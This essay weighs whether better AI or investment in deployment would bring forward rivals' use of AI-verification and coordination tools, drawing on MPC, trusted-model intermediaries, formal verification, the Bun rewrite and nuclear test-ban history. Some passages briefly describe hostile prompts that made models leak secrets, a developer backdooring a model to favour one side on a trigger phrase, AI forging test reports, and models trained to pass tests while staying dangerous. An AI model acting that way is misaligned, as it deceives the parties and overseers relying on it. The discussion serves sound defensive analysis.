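Forethought lists six technologies roughly in order of how achievable they are today, and puts confidential monitoring last. It considers this technology technically difficult because the really useful versions may need very high reliability. It suggests starting with easier jobs, such as checking that a company in a lawsuit has withheld only legally privileged documents.

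*Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference* (Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues, 2025) sets out what such an intermediary would need. The parties agree on a model, its instructions, what they may enter and what it may output. In one example, a regulator wants to know whether a company stores customers' data safely, but the company doesn't want to show its code. The model reads the code and can output only "yes" or "no".

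The model must keep nothing from one job to the next. Information must flow only along paths that the parties have agreed on and can check. The model must also be able to do the task and do it as the parties expect. Shumailov and his colleagues at Google and Google DeepMind judged that all these properties were only partly achievable.

Restricting the output limits what can leak, but only if the parties also limit the number of questions. A yes-or-no answer reveals at most one bit of information, but twenty answers to well-chosen questions can pick out one possibility from about a million.

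The guarantees are also weaker than those of MPC, which rest on mathematical proofs. Shumailov and colleagues think this is partly unavoidable, because a request in ordinary language doesn't correspond to one exact calculation. They expect cryptography to remain the better choice for small, well-defined problems.

The researchers tested this on a puzzle with a definite answer. They showed Gemini 1.5 Flash a colouring of each of 1,000 small random networks and asked whether any two connected points had the same colour. It was right only 35 per cent of the time. Newer models would probably do much better, but the researchers noticed that the model succeeded more often when it wrote a program to do the check. An intermediary could therefore leave exact questions to ordinary programs and use its judgement only for the rest.

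### A prototype and its leaks

*Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (Duddu and He, September 2026) reports a working prototype that ran three small language models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, in the protected environment of an H100. The models answered questions about a private document, found the categories that several private lists had in common, and answered questions from a private database.

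The hardware kept outsiders away from the data, but it couldn't stop a model from revealing sensitive details in its answers. Hostile questions made the undefended models repeat them in 49 to 100 per cent of cases, depending on the model and the task. Duddu and He then trained the models to resist such questions and had another model check every answer and rewrite any that leaked. With both defences, the average leak rate was no higher than 5 per cent for any type of question they tested.

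The system took 10 to 12 seconds to answer a question about a document when the answer was clean, and about 40 seconds when the answer needed rewriting. An MPC system that Duddu and He cite takes about five minutes to produce one token with a model of similar size. For tasks that need a language model, the protected chip is therefore far more practical than cryptography alone.

Even a 1 per cent leak rate would be too high if rivals can keep asking questions. If each hostile question independently had a 1 per cent chance of causing a leak, a rival who asked 100 would have a 63 per cent chance of getting at least one. The true rate may also be higher than the measured one. Duddu and He used the same model, Qwen3-8B, to filter out paraphrased secrets and to count those that got through, so the count may omit leaks that the filter missed.

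Their software also marked the sensitive details in advance by looking for things like names. A developer's most valuable secret might be a training method, which is much harder to mark. Better AI could help, since a filter has to understand the method to recognise a disguised description of it. But the rival could also use better AI to write its questions.

### The intermediary still needs a machine

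Duddu and He assume that every party trusts the chip's maker. They also leave out side channels, which are attacks that infer secrets from clues such as timing or power use. Two companies might accept those assumptions, but two hostile states have little reason to. Until the hardware is ready, a better model would not lead such states to use the intermediary any sooner.

But the hardware problem is smaller for an intermediary than for chip monitoring. Monitoring requires trustworthy devices on a huge number of chips in a rival's buildings, while an intermediary might need only one machine, in a room that both sides guard. Shumailov and colleagues imagine a chip built to run a single model. Inspectors would compare X-ray images of the chip with its blueprints, put it in a cage that blocks radio signals, and cut the power after each job to erase its memory.

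A complete inspection would destroy an advanced chip, so the two sides could use an older, simpler one and wait longer for each answer. An intermediary that takes a week to read a year of test reports would still be useful, but a device that monitors a training run has to keep up with it.

A model can be biased even if it runs on a trusted machine. Attestation can show which model ran, but not whether its developer trained it to favour one side when a particular phrase appears. If the parties choose an open model, both can examine it, but each can also practise on its own copy until it finds wording that fools the model. Shumailov and colleagues mention this drawback, and more capable models won't necessarily remove it.

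The intermediary also depends on the records it receives. A developer could use AI to write a year of false but consistent test reports. A good AI auditor might notice small contradictions that a human would miss, which could make commitments to records more useful. But it would be competing against AI that writes better forgeries.

The argument from judgement therefore defeats premise 1 for agreements whose terms require judgement. No amount of money for standards or chips would enable MPC to decide whether testing was adequate. The premise still holds for sealed bids, totals and other tasks that the parties can define exactly.

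Rivals can often move an agreement from one class to the other by changing its terms. They could replace "adequate testing" with a list of twelve tests and a pass mark for each, much as arms-control treaties count missiles instead of judging intentions. A fixed program could then check compliance, but a developer might train its model to pass the tests while leaving it dangerous in other ways. The value of an AI intermediary depends on how much protection the parties would lose by simplifying the terms.

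Besides being capable, the missing AI has to behave reliably when both of its clients are trying to manipulate it, and someone has to pay for the tests that would show this. Forethought doubts that commercial incentives will be enough for confidential monitoring and wants philanthropists and governments to contribute. So although Forethought expects much of the benefit to come from AI, its view is compatible with investing in deployment.

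### Half a million lines in eleven days

Premise 4 is more vulnerable to what AI has already done for programming. Bun is a program that runs JavaScript outside a browser. Its developers had written it in the language Zig and kept having to fix memory errors that another language, Rust, largely prevents. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Sumner used Anthropic's model Claude to translate Bun's 535,496 lines into Rust in 11 days in May 2026.

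Sumner first spent about three hours with Claude working out how to translate common patterns, then tried the method on three of the 1,448 files. At the peak, about 64 copies of Claude worked at once. One copy translated each piece, and at least two others looked for mistakes. The reviewers saw only the changed code and had instructions to assume it was wrong.

The port cost about $165,000 at public prices. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year. He has since found and fixed 19 errors that the port introduced. He works at Anthropic, which owns Bun and makes Claude, so he has an interest in a good result. But Willison (2026), a software developer, found signs of the new version in his copy of Anthropic's coding tool, which supports the claim that the port is in use.

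Bun already had a test suite with more than a million checks, which worked for either version because the developers had written them in a third language. Few coordination tools have a comparable suite, and tests are less useful for checking secrecy. For example, a sealed-bid program could use the same "random" number every time and still pass every test of whether commitments open correctly. After the first bid was opened, anyone could use that number to guess the later ones.

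### Proofs that a rival can recheck

Formal verification can rule out many errors that tests miss. A programmer writes an exact specification of what the code should do and a mathematical proof that the code does it, and a small program checks every step of the proof. But Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* says that even experts often take ten times as long to write a proof that a program can check as to write the same proof by hand.

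AI suits formal verification because the proof checker rejects a wrong proof no matter who wrote it. Klaus, Tolmach and Conejero (2026) relied on this in *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers*, when they had AI systems complete proofs about cryptographic code for the Ethereum Foundation.

Verifying software can cost very little once the specification exists. *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* (2026) presents CryptoProver, a system that wrote the internal specifications and proofs for one cryptographic library in 11.4 hours, with recorded AI fees of $466.99. People had to state what each main function should do and supply a library of trusted mathematical facts.

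Large companies have started to work this way. Amazon Web Services (2026) says its staff wrote all their proofs for ML-KEM, the post-quantum standard for agreeing on a key, by hand before the release of Claude Opus 4.6. Microsoft's *Verifying Rust cryptography in SymCrypt, from standards to code* announces verified versions of ML-KEM and the SHA-3 hash function, and says AI agents helped scale up the work.

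Better models would probably help further. *ShannonProver* (2026) found that AI agents could do a substantial part of machine-checked cryptographic proofs, but their success at splitting a large proof into smaller ones depended strongly on the model's capability.

Proofs that are easy to produce could be especially useful to rivals, because each side could run the checker on its own computer without trusting the people or the AI that wrote the proof. In the Estonian study of tax and education records, the tax board reviewed the MPC code before it agreed to supply data. A proof might have shortened that review, so AI could speed up part of the approval process as well as the programming.

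The reviewers would still have to read the specification and check which parts of the program the proof covers. Kobeissi (2026) describes 13 vulnerabilities in two cryptographic libraries from the company CE Labs, whose developers had formally verified parts of the code. Nine were in unverified code, and one of these caused decryption failures in the messaging app Signal. The other four were in the verified specifications and proofs, and included a wrong constant.

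CE Labs had said that nobody had found bugs in its verified code. Kobeissi's firm, Symbolic Software (2026), published its objection during a public dispute between the two companies. Whoever is right about the wording, a proof can't correct a mistaken specification. CryptoProver takes its main specifications as given, so it makes proofs easier to produce without removing this risk. Two rivals would also have to negotiate a specification they both accept.

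### Why more code has not meant much more software

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) measured how far AI's gains in programming reach finished products. They studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who started using an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, then compared what the two did next.

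| Stage of work | Output after adopting all three generations of AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times as much |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Coding activity, measured by commits, rose 180 per cent, but releases rose only 30 per cent. The researchers attribute the gap to work that people still do, such as reviewing changes. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the output of one stage and human effort at the next, so extra code does little to make up for a shortage of reviewers.

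A simplified version of their model shows how strong this limit is. Let *X* be the amount of code, *H* the human work of reviewing and releasing it, and *Y* the finished software, all starting at 1. If code and human work count equally, an elasticity of 0.25 gives

*Y* = (½*X*^−3 + ½*H*^−3)^(−1/3)

Doubling the code while people's contribution, *H*, stays at 1 raises *Y* to 1.21, and unlimited code raises it only to 1.26. The equal weights are an assumption, and the full model has several stages, but each stage has a similar ceiling as long as people's contribution stays fixed.

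Demirer and colleagues found more new apps across four app marketplaces, but no increase in total use during the apps' first three months. They couldn't tell whether the extra apps were poor or users needed more time to find them.

The study doesn't measure what happened to any particular coordination tool, and it leaves out most software that companies write for themselves. The gain in releases has also grown with each generation of tools, from 10 per cent with early autocomplete to 30 per cent with all three. If AI takes over more of the reviewing, *H* is no longer fixed and the ceiling rises.

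Bun's port had a similar delay. Sumner merged the new code into the project's main version on 14 May, after 11 days of work. Anthropic's coding tool began using it on 17 June. On 19 July, more than nine weeks after the merge, the public could still get it only as a preview. That is much faster than a year of rewriting by hand, but most of the time up to then was spent on steps after the translation.

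### How fast organisations change

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue more broadly in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that adoption will be slow. They distinguish between progress in AI methods, the development of products that use them, and diffusion, the spread of those products through the economy. In their view, diffusion can go only as fast as people, organisations and institutions change, and it is slowest where mistakes are dangerous. Electric motors, for example, did little for factories until owners rearranged the buildings and the work around them, which took decades.

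The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, disputes this in *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025). It points out that many people started using chatbots at work without waiting for their organisations to adapt. AI companies can also use their own systems to speed up research before the rest of the economy changes.

The history of Bun offers some support to both sides. Anthropic put half a million lines of translated code into one of its main products within five weeks of the merge, because it controlled the code, the tests and the product. Two governments that had to approve a shared verification system would control much less, and a mistake could do them far more harm, so Narayanan and Kapoor's account fits their situation better.

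The argument from cost defeats premise 4 where scarce engineers are the main obstacle. Unusual statistical analyses with MPC are a clear example, because a statistics office could soon get code and proofs that it could never have paid experts to write. The argument fails where the parties are waiting for a legal decision, a contract or a new generation of chips. AI can prepare the legal documents and contracts faster, but officials and rivals still have to agree to them.

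### Flaws that both sides can find

The skills that let AI check cryptographic software also let it look for ways to break that software. The essay *Formal Verification* reports that one Anthropic researcher worked with Claude for a week to develop an attack on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme. Another built software that let Claude find, without human help, an attack on AES, a standard that protects much of the world's data. Each result cost roughly $100,000 in model fees.

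Cryptographers use "attack" for any method that improves on the best known one, even if it works only on a weakened version of the cipher or would take millions of years. These results therefore don't imply that anyone can read data encrypted with AES. The price of these searches matters more, because a government could pay for a thousand of them with $100 million.

Defenders can run the same searches. Since the port, Bun's developers have had Claude carry out 11 rounds of security review. They also continuously feed random inputs to parts of the program, and Claude proposes a fix for each error this reveals. People review these fixes, and there had been about 15 by July.

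AI that helps attackers and defenders equally can still leave a tool less secure, because defenders have to repair flaws as well as find them. In an invented example, a tool has one flaw when its owners install it, and a repair takes 60 days to reach every machine.

| | Without AI | Both sides search ten times faster |
|---|---|---|
| Defender finds the flaw | Day 300 | Day 30 |
| Attacker finds the flaw | Day 400 | Day 40 |
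| Every machine has the repair | Day 360 | Day 90 |
| Period of exposure | None | 50 days |

The defender finds the flaw first in both cases, but with AI the attacker has 50 days to exploit it. If the repair took only five days, there would be no exposure. If the flaw were in the silicon, the exposure could last until the owners replaced the chips. Defenders get the most from AI when they can search a design for flaws before anyone installs it, because attackers usually can't exploit flaws in a tool that doesn't exist yet.

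New attacks can also expose old secrets. Suppose someone recorded the encrypted messages between the three firms that averaged their security spending. If an attack on the encryption later revealed them all, the eavesdropper could combine the parts of each figure with the published subtotals to work out what each firm spent. A software update would protect only later messages.

Attestation fails more dangerously. If one state secretly learns to forge its chips' reports, it has a strong incentive to stay in the agreement while it cheats. The other state keeps to the limits because the reports look genuine, and may end up worse off than if it had never relied on them.

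This argument refutes neither premise 1 nor premise 4. Premise 1 still holds because the tools work without better AI until someone breaks them, although their owners may need AI to keep them secure. The argument also doesn't show that AI will remove the obstacles to adoption, which it would need to do to refute premise 4. If the argument is right, AI may add an obstacle, since buyers have reason to hesitate over hardware that could become insecure within a few years.

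Deployment investment should pay for searching designs for flaws with the best available AI before manufacture, which costs little compared with replacing millions of chips. It should also pay for devices with parts that inspectors can swap quickly, which would shorten the time devices stay exposed after someone finds a flaw.

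## Order of AI capabilities or investment in deployment

Premise 5 is that changing the order in which AI capabilities arrive would have little effect on when rivals start using coordination tools, and that investing in deployment would have more. Most people who worry about order want a protection to be in use before the danger it guards against arrives. Removing an obstacle to adoption can achieve that as well as a better model can, so investing in deployment can serve the same goal as changing the order, though the premise makes them sound like competing uses for the same money.

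### Getting the protection in place first

Lizka Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt set out this view for Forethought in March 2025. They don't expect anyone to bring an important AI application forward by decades, because companies tend to build valuable products soon after they become possible. Extra effort may bring the most profitable applications forward by only weeks or months, but it may gain many months, or even years, for applications that few companies have a reason to build or that something other than AI is holding back.

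Getting a defensive tool a few months sooner matters most when it would otherwise arrive shortly after the threat it counters. Suppose that in 20 months AI makes it easy to disguise a forbidden training run as ordinary work, and that a program that can detect the disguise will be ready in 22. If the program is ready three months sooner, nobody can use the disguise without risking detection. If the program were due in 40 months, the same gain would only shorten the period of exposure from 20 months to 17.

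Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt describe four ways to gain time:

- Collect data and write tests that developers can use to train AI for the task.
- Build software around existing models that makes them better at it.
- Persuade AI companies or governments to spend more computing power on it.
- Remove barriers that have nothing to do with AI, such as awkward software, a poor reputation or institutions that aren't ready.

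Better data, better software and more computing power make the AI available sooner, while removing the other barriers gets it used sooner. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt recommend choosing between these approaches based on the most likely bottleneck for each application. They could therefore accept premise 5 for one tool and reject it for another.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed the general idea in 2002 and called it differential technological development. He suggested slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the dangers of nature or of other technologies. Twenty years later, Jonas Sandbrink and colleagues restated the idea as a principle about the relative timing of technologies. They wanted governments to delay technologies that increase risk and to advance those that defend against risk, or that make risky technologies safer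 or replace them. Their example of a replacement is low-emission energy. Governments helped wind and solar power spread by subsidising installation, so in that case investing in deployment was a way to change the order of technologies.

Speeding up a protection is also easier to do alone than delaying a danger. One funder can pay for a monitoring program, but a company that holds back a dangerous capability achieves little if its competitors carry on. Delay usually requires an agreement between rivals, who may need coordination tools to reach one.

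### Work that has to start early

Some parts of a tool take so long to make that funders have to pay for them before anyone knows whether the AI will be ready. In the Center for Humane Technology's 2026 interview *We Need AI Treaties. This is How We Get Them*, Tim Fist of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, said engineers have to settle an AI chip's design about a year before manufacture begins. He said at least another year then passes before the new chips provide most of the world's AI computing power. Nobody has finished designing a verifiable chip, and even if the design were finished today, the chip would take about two years or more to spread.

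Fist also said that many people at leading AI companies expected, within 18 months, a system that could design and build its own successor. If that forecast and his timetable are both right, the chips will come at least six months too late. The forecast may well be wrong, since the people making it are building such systems and may be overconfident. But even if such a system were three years away, engineers would have only one year to design the chip and let attackers test it.

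With less time than that, governments would have to rely on existing chips and human inspectors. Fist thinks they could set up a basic system within 12 months by combining today's security features with inspections, although anyone willing to tamper with the chips could easily break it. His team calculated that about 10,000 inspections a year would give 90 per cent confidence that all the world's AI chips were where they should be, compared with the roughly 3,000 inspections the International Atomic Energy Agency carries out each year. Hiring and training inspectors is also an investment in deployment, and it takes less time than redesigning a chip.

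*Verifying International Agreements on AI* recommends starting with pilots, then expert attacks, and leaving manufacture until last. This sequence adds to the case for an early start, because a government that urgently needs verification can double the budget for manufacture but still has to wait for the attacks to be carried out. Trust also takes time, since people will want to see an AI arbitrator settle small disputes before they let it settle large ones, as Forethought's design sketches point out, and nobody can be sure how courts will treat its decisions until someone challenges one.

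Forethought also expects the market to supply some coordination tools sooner than others. A company that uses AI to negotiate a contract or find a business partner gets most of the benefit, so it has a reason to pay for the tool. Confidential monitoring may need a large investment before it works, and much of the benefit goes to people who pay nothing, such as everyone spared the consequences of an arms race. Diplomats will probably adopt new tools more slowly than businesses. These are reasons to spend public or charitable money on monitoring rather than on tools that companies will build anyway.

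In *AI Verification*, Harack (2026) is more hopeful about commercial demand. Customers would like proof of which model they are using and what happens to their data, and the same verification system could show compliance with company standards, national laws and treaties. Harack thinks confidential computing is good enough to start with for commercial models, and that a fuller system needs a few years of research, engineering and policymaking. Progress in commercial attestation supports his optimism better than the slower work on protection against hostile governments does.

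### What AI may make obsolete

Money spent early can also be wasted. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt expect AI to make some current work obsolete, and they suggest postponing a job if AI will later do it cheaply. Suppose a program that analyses chip records would cost £10 million to write today, but only £1 million in two years because AI would do most of the work. Writing it today is worthwhile if two extra years of use are worth more than the additional £9 million. But if the devices that collect the records take three years to install, the program can't be used until then, so the additional £9 million would be wasted.

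A tool that soon becomes obsolete can still be worth building if it is useful during a critical period. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt make this point about software that improves an existing model but may be unnecessary once the next model arrives. A crude monitoring program could likewise be valuable if it kept an agreement in place during a year when the parties would otherwise have raced.

Some of the things a funder pays for go out of date faster than others. AI can already write and check much of the code that coordination tools need, so code is a poor thing to build far in advance. A power meter on a rack, an inspector with a security clearance and a regulation that permits secure computation will keep most of their value when better models arrive. Physical equipment can also become outdated, but designers can reduce that risk by allowing its rules to be changed.

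Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies*, favour flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, the secure processors that the Survival and Flourishing Fund has supported, partly because their rules can change. If enough parties to an agreement approved, they could send the processors new rules, such as a lower limit on the size of training runs. Governments could therefore install the hardware before agreeing on the rules. But anyone who gained control of the updates would gain power over the chips, so the proposal calls for joint approval and open designs. Ammann helped write the reports that proposed these devices. Nobody has yet shown that the devices would withstand a determined state.

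### Tools for cartels and plotters

Faster deployment could also help groups whose cooperation harms others, such as price-fixing cartels. Like two states with a treaty, cartel members each need to know whether the others are keeping to the agreement. Suppose four cement makers secretly agree to charge 120 euros a tonne. Each could win customers by charging 110, and each knows that the others could do the same, so the cartel may collapse. With secure multi-party computation, the firms could compare their invoices and learn only whether anyone had undercut the price, without creating a shared file of prices that a competition authority could seize.

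The same methods might help people plan a coup. An officer who asks colleagues whether they would join takes a great risk, because any of them could report the plot. A protocol that revealed the names of willing officers only once there were enough of them would make asking much safer.

Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt warn that some coordination tools could help small groups take and keep power. They worry most about tools for making commitments. A state that could bind itself to carry out a threat automatically could use the threat for extortion, and others might race to bind themselves first. People could also permanently commit to a choice they would later regret.

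Forethought still expects the benefits of some versions to outweigh the harm, partly because society could use the tools to organise against cartels and plotters. It also thinks someone will build the tools anyway, so careful people who start early can influence which versions spread. But it calls the balance of harm and benefit an open question, and it has a stake in the answer because it encourages people to build such tools.

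For premise 5, how a funder speeds up deployment matters because of the danger of misuse. If secure computation becomes cheap and easy for everyone, cartels can use it too. Equipment that monitors a data centre with thousands of chips is of little use to a cartel of four cement makers, though a government could abuse it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes limiting checks to large-scale computing and requiring several parties to approve any enforcement. Its recommended research leaves out technologies with a high potential for abuse, such as lie detection.

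### A test limit that waited 16 years

Neither better AI nor investment in deployment will help if governments don't want an agreement, but it is hard to tell from politicians' statements whether this is the real obstacle. When an interviewer asked Vice President JD Vance whether the United States would pause AI development if the risks became intolerable, he said he didn't know, partly because China might not pause. Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse infer that a lack of assurance could become the main barrier to a deal. But a politician who opposed a pause for other reasons could give the same answer.

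Nuclear testing shows how much the two explanations can differ. In July 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. Both governments wanted a success for the summit where they signed it, and they also needed an agreement to strengthen their temporary détente, according to *On the "Threshold" Test Ban Treaties of 1974–76* (Timerbaev, 2007). The US Senate did not approve the treaty until September 1990, although both countries said they were keeping to the limit in the meantime.

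Verification was the official reason for much of the delay. American experts estimated the size of Soviet tests from the shaking they caused at distant seismic stations, using a formula based mainly on tests in Nevada. The hot rock deep under Nevada absorbs more of the shaking than the rock under the Soviet sites, so a Soviet test looked bigger than an American test of the same size. Experts had known about such differences since the 1960s. In 1965 the United States set off an 80-kiloton explosion in Alaska, and the Nevada formula gave a size of 300 kilotons.

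In 1977 a panel of government scientists agreed to correct for this, but cautiously applied only about half the correction the data suggested. Some Soviet tests therefore still seemed to exceed the limit, and from 1981 to 1990 the US government repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations. The treaty provided a remedy by requiring each side to tell the other the true size of some of its tests, but only once the treaty was ratified. The United States delayed ratification partly because it was unsure how large the Soviet tests were. The exchange took place in June 1988.

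Officials and their critics also disagreed about how much uncertainty mattered. Officials described the seismic method as accurate to within a factor of two, meaning that 95 per cent of estimates for a 150-kiloton test would lie between 75 and 300 kilotons. *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993) objects that officials then spoke as if the Soviet Union could safely test at 300 kilotons. Such a test would have had only about one chance in 40 of measuring 150 kilotons or less, and an equal chance of measuring over 600. A government planning to cheat could not have known which way the error would go.

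Experts could also have reduced the random part of the error by combining different kinds of seismic wave. If each method is accurate to within a factor *K* and the errors of *Z* methods are independent, the combined estimate is accurate to within

*F* = *K*^(1/√*Z*)

With *K* = 2 and three methods, *F* is about 1.5, so 95 per cent of estimates for a 150-kiloton test would lie between 100 and 225 kilotons.

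The Reagan administration instead wanted to use a method called CORRTEX. Technicians lower a cable into a hole about ten metres from the bomb, and the speed at which the shock wave crushes the cable shows the size of the explosion. The administration said CORRTEX would be accurate to within a factor of 1.3, but Congress's Office of Technology Assessment concluded in 1988 that it would not be much better than seismic methods properly corrected for local rock. CORRTEX also appealed to opponents of a complete test ban because it could never detect a secret test, since it works only if the tester gives notice and lets the other side drill a hole nearby.

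van der Vink and Paine conclude that the main obstacle to further limits was the unwillingness of several American administrations to consider ending tests, rather than any weakness in verification. Paine worked for an environmental group and van der Vink for a consortium of seismologists, so both had reasons to defend seismic methods. But a former Pentagon official supported part of their account. He wrote in 1988 that some people in the government valued the limitations of CORRTEX because discussing it used up time and held off demands for a complete ban.

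### What came first in 1988

The two governments broke the deadlock with the Joint Verification Experiment, in which each measured one of the other's nuclear explosions. The table separates the technical work from the political decisions that led up to it.

| Date | Technical work | Political decisions |
|---|---|---|
| 1965 | A test in Alaska shows how far the Nevada formula can mislead | |
| 1974 | | The two countries sign the treaty |
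| 1985 | | Gorbachev comes to power and suspends Soviet tests for 19 months |
| 1986 | US officials predict the accuracy of CORRTEX from four trials in Nevada | |
| December 1987 | | Reagan and Gorbachev's governments agree on a joint experiment |
| August and September 1988 | Both sides measure explosions in Nevada and Kazakhstan | |
| September 1990 | | The Senate approves the treaty unanimously |

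The methods existed before the governments were willing to test them together. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment* attributes the project to improved U.S.-Soviet relations after Gorbachev came to power. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S.-Soviet Pact Calls for Joint Blast Verification System Tests* reports that the Soviet government had feared that Americans working so close to a bomb might spy on its design, but dropped its political objections. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S., Soviets Seem Near Accord on Verifying Limited A-Tests* reported that both governments were under pressure to finish quickly so that their leaders would have arms control measures to initial.

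They signed the agreement for the experiment on 30 May 1988, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *30 Years Since a Historic Breakthrough*, and the first explosion took place in Nevada 79 days later. They could not have moved that fast if the measuring equipment had still needed several years of research.

The CORRTEX estimate for the American explosion was about 155 to 163 kilotons, over the legal limit, while the Soviet seismic estimate was 140. This was awkward for the Americans, but their officials said the test was clearly within the limit and carried on. If accuracy had been the real obstacle to ratification, the result should have caused more trouble than it did.

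The experiment still helped. The James Martin Center says that the steps scientists worked out at the two sites made ratification possible, and the leader of the Soviet technical team thought the chance to talk to American nuclear physicists was the most important result. But approval took longer than the experiment. In November 1987 an American official named Barker said that the treaties could go to the Senate within six months if Moscow accepted CORRTEX (Los Angeles Times, 1987), but the Senate voted almost three years later.

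A working method of verification also did not lead straight to a complete ban on nuclear testing. On the day of the Nevada explosion, the White House said that the United States had to continue testing for as long as it relied on nuclear weapons (Reagan Library, 1988). After finishing the verification rules, the Bush administration asked for an unspecified period of experience with them before it would consider further limits.

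Janet Egan of CNAS, who took part in the same interview as Fist, draws a different lesson from nuclear testing. She says that doubts about distinguishing small underground explosions from earthquakes slowed progress towards a complete ban for quite a while. Scientists built the monitoring network anyway, and it has detected all six North Korean tests. In her account, better tools removed a real objection. But even with good monitoring, the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty has not entered into force, because the United States and several other states whose ratification is required have not ratified it.

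Rivals can sometimes do technical work together before they agree on a treaty. In *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) cite the 1988 experiment as a precedent and find that research on verifying AI agreements may be well suited to such cooperation. They checked whether joint research would advance dangerous AI, help a rival catch up, expose secrets or create opportunities for sabotage. A joint pilot would also give each government an easy way to find out whether the other was serious.

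### The calls of 2026

AI developers and governments showed more interest in slowing AI in 2026. In September, two months after the developers' July request for pacing tools, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed outside evaluators working inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation, according to the news agency ANI. Later that month, the United States announced a channel with China for AI incidents and a dialogue on very advanced AI, Axios reported.

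These events look more like 1985 than December 1987, when Reagan and Gorbachev's governments agreed to test two particular methods of verifying treaties that both countries had already signed. The American and Chinese governments have agreed to talk, but they have not announced a limit that anyone would need to verify.

Funding and pilot projects have so far been modest. The known pilots include Amodo's single rack of chips and Lucid Computing's test site. Fist believed that fewer than 50 people in the world were working on the engineering. He estimated that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tracks what leading AI models can do, had about 30 staff and a budget of about $15 million. Neither government appears to have followed the calls with a large programme to build verification tools.

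The quickest result was Anthropic's promise to accept embedded evaluators. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company would do the same. Embedded evaluators work inside a company with access to its systems, so they don't need secure chips. Two American companies may accept an outside evaluator they both trust, but a Chinese company is less likely to accept an American one, so coordination tools between states are still needed.

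Fist suggests that OpenAI and Anthropic could set up a data centre, train some models there and try to prove to each other what they had done. The companies could easily afford this, so it would be a useful test of demand. If they keep calling for such tools but never try one, lack of money is unlikely to be the reason.

### When order, deployment or neither decides the date

A formula can combine these possibilities. Let *A* be the month when the AI component is ready, *H* the month when the hardware and other parts are ready, and *W* the month when the governments want an agreement. Let *T* be the time for technical tests and *G* the time for official approval. If engineers can run the tests before the governments want an agreement, use begins in month

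*U* = max(max(*A*, *H*) + *T*, *W*) + *G*

Suppose the two countries whose AI is ready at month 12 and whose hardware is ready at month 36 want an agreement only from month 48, and their 24 months of approval are split equally between *T* and *G*. If tests are funded early, they run from month 36 to month 48, official approval follows, and use begins at month 60. If nobody pays for tests until the governments ask for them, use begins at month 72. Early funding for tests therefore brings use forward by a year without shortening any step.

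In this case, speeding up the hardware by six months would not bring use forward any further, because the governments would not yet want the tool. If they wanted it six months sooner, that alone would not help either, because the tests would not be finished. Both changes together would bring use forward to month 54. Political work and deployment investment can therefore each look useless when judged separately.

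| Situation | What changes the date most | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The AI component will be ready last | The order of AI capabilities | An intermediary that judges whether safety testing was adequate |
| Hardware, tests or approval will be ready last, and the parties want the tool | Deployment investment, including research | Attestation that two rival states can trust |
| The tool works, but nobody wants the agreement | Neither | Comparing nuclear warheads without revealing their design |

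As in the original timetable, delaying the danger can still protect the two countries without changing *U*. Investing in deployment is better if it can close the same gap more cheaply, or if the delay would need an agreement that nobody can yet verify.

Lack of demand makes preparation less valuable but not worthless, because demand can appear suddenly. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* cites the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the Cuban missile crisis, both of which led to relatively quick international cooperation. Suppose preparing a tool costs $100 million and there is a 5 per cent chance that governments will want it in time. The spending is justified if having the tool ready would then be worth more than $2 billion. People can reasonably disagree about that chance, and a funder who puts it at 0.1 per cent would need a benefit of more than $100 billion.
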